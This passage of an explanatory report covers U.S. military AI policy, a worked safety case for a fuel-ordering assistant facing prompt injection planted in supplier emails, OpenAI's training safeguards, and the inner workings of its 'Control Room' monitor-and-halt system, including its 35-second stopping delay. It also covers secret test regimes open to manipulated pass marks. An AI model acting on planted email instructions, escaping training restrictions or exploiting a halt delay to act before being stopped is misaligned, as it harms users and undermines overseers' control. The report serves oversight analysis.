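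Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticizes it for paying only "lip service" to civil liberties. NSPM-11 does forbid unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for preventing it. But it names no test that would detect such surveillance, a weakness the contracts share.

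Congress has considered writing its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft Senate legislation on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a shorter House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass. If Congress did put requirements into law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

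### A safety case for the fuel assistant

None of these rules requires a safety case, which is a written explanation of why the test results justify a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, takes the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A safety case for the fuel-ordering assistant might address one kind of misuse, in which an outsider plants instructions in a supplier's email. The numbers in this example are invented.

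| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any year, the chance that planted text leads an officer to approve a wrong delivery is below 5%. |
| Threat model | The attacker has no account but knows the filters, has practised on a public version of the model, and gets at most 100 emails a year to the assistant. |
| Evidence about the model | Testers with the same access looked for the best attack, then tried it 300 more times. It changed the draft order 6 times. |
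| Evidence about the officers | Testers planted 300 wrong orders during normal shifts, and the officers caught them all. |
| Assumptions | The testers are at least as skilled as the attacker. Officers check the original email. The model, filters and workload stay the same. |
| Trigger for withdrawal | The office returns to manual ordering after any real diversion, any missed test error or any change of model, until new tests support the claim. |

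Six successes in 300 attempts is 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%. For the officers, 300 catches without a miss give an upper bound of 1%. The yearly risk is therefore at most about

100 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4%,

which is just under the claimed 5%. Each bound has up to a one-in-twenty chance of being too low, so the two together support the claim with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

The calculation also shows how much the claim depends on its assumptions. If tired officers miss 5% of wrong orders, the yearly risk rises to about 18%. If the attacker can send 1,000 emails instead of 100, it rises to about 33%. A reviewer should question the figure of 100 emails first, because it comes from someone's judgement about an opponent, not from a test of the model.

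The trigger comes from the same calculation. One missed error in 300 raises the upper bound on the officers' miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the yearly risk to about 6%, so the claim no longer holds. Without a trigger set in advance, a busy office could easily dismiss one miss as bad luck.

If testers plant ten wrong orders among the 200 each day, they need 30 days to reach 300, and 30 days is all the Pentagon allows for installing a new model. Some of the evidence about the officers may remain valid when the model changes, because it measures people. But a new model that writes more convincing summaries might make the officers less careful.

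A safety case can be persuasive and wrong. The people who write it usually want to deploy the system, so they may choose a weak attacker or leave out an inconvenient path to failure. This case covers only planted text, so the assistant could satisfy its claim and still regularly order petrol for diesel trucks. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing threats as well as check the calculations.

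### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to its own training. In its September document, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier model's reinforcement learning continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable. The guidelines concern training and misaligned behaviour, and do not provide a safety case for a Pentagon deployment or for protection against jailbreaks.

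OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews are useful because the main danger during training is that the model escapes its restrictions, while after release millions of people can try to misuse it.

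OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that also lets the company stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. A monitoring model reviews the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks for model output, the software checks the job's permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.

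That time does not include detecting the problem. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model can write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, more than enough to place a fuel order or send a damaging command. The halt limits how long an incident lasts, but other safeguards have to prevent the first harmful action.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it controls. This is a good rule for research, where a pause mostly wastes time and money. A headquarters that depends on a model during an attack might want the model to keep running, because otherwise a fault in the safety system would cut staff off from it when they most need it. Under NSPM-11, a developer that kept such a switch over a military system would also have the capability that agencies must rule out. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, while customer services use a separate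 set-up, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil or to the Pentagon's classified service.

OpenAI itself makes the final decision about releasing a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation also works for the organisation that wants the weapon, but in an office separate from the programme building it.

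OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic and "systemic" risks under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. Errors such as naming the wrong depot or omitting a patient's allergy would rarely qualify, so a model could satisfy those procedures and still be unfit for a particular military job.

### Secret tests

Government and industry increasingly settle these questions in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the two were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and agencies are to publish their standard test methods only "where appropriate". Outsiders usually learn only what the parties choose to disclose about CAISI's tests of new models.

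Keeping jailbreaks and test materials secret has advantages. Attackers can use a published jailbreak before developers fix it, and published test prompts soon lose their value. Realistic military tests also need realistic documents, which may reveal sources, plans or the weaknesses of a weapon. GAO withheld its prompts and the attack plans for similar reasons.

An outsider who hears only that a classified model "passed" cannot tell whether it was tested on 30 cases or 30,000, whether the attackers adapted their methods, whether the filters blocked half of all legitimate work, or whether officials lowered the pass mark after a disappointing result. The agency that wants the model and the company that sells it both benefit from a favourable result.

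Much of this information could be public without helping an attacker. An evaluator can publish the type of task, the number of trials and failures, the testers' hours and level of access, the rate of false refusals and the date of the model version, while keeping the prompts secret. Some numbers may need protection too, since a high failure rate on a named system would encourage enemies to attack it. Staff with security clearances from GAO, an inspector general or a congressional committee could then check the full record and publish their judgement of the testing method.

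Evaluators can also make later cheating detectable by publishing, before testing begins, a hash of the file that contains the test cases and the pass mark. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals almost nothing about a long, unpredictable file, but an inspector with security clearance can recompute it afterwards to confirm that nobody changed the test. Without such a record, an agency whose model failed 12 of 300 cases could remove those 12 and report a perfect score on the other 288.
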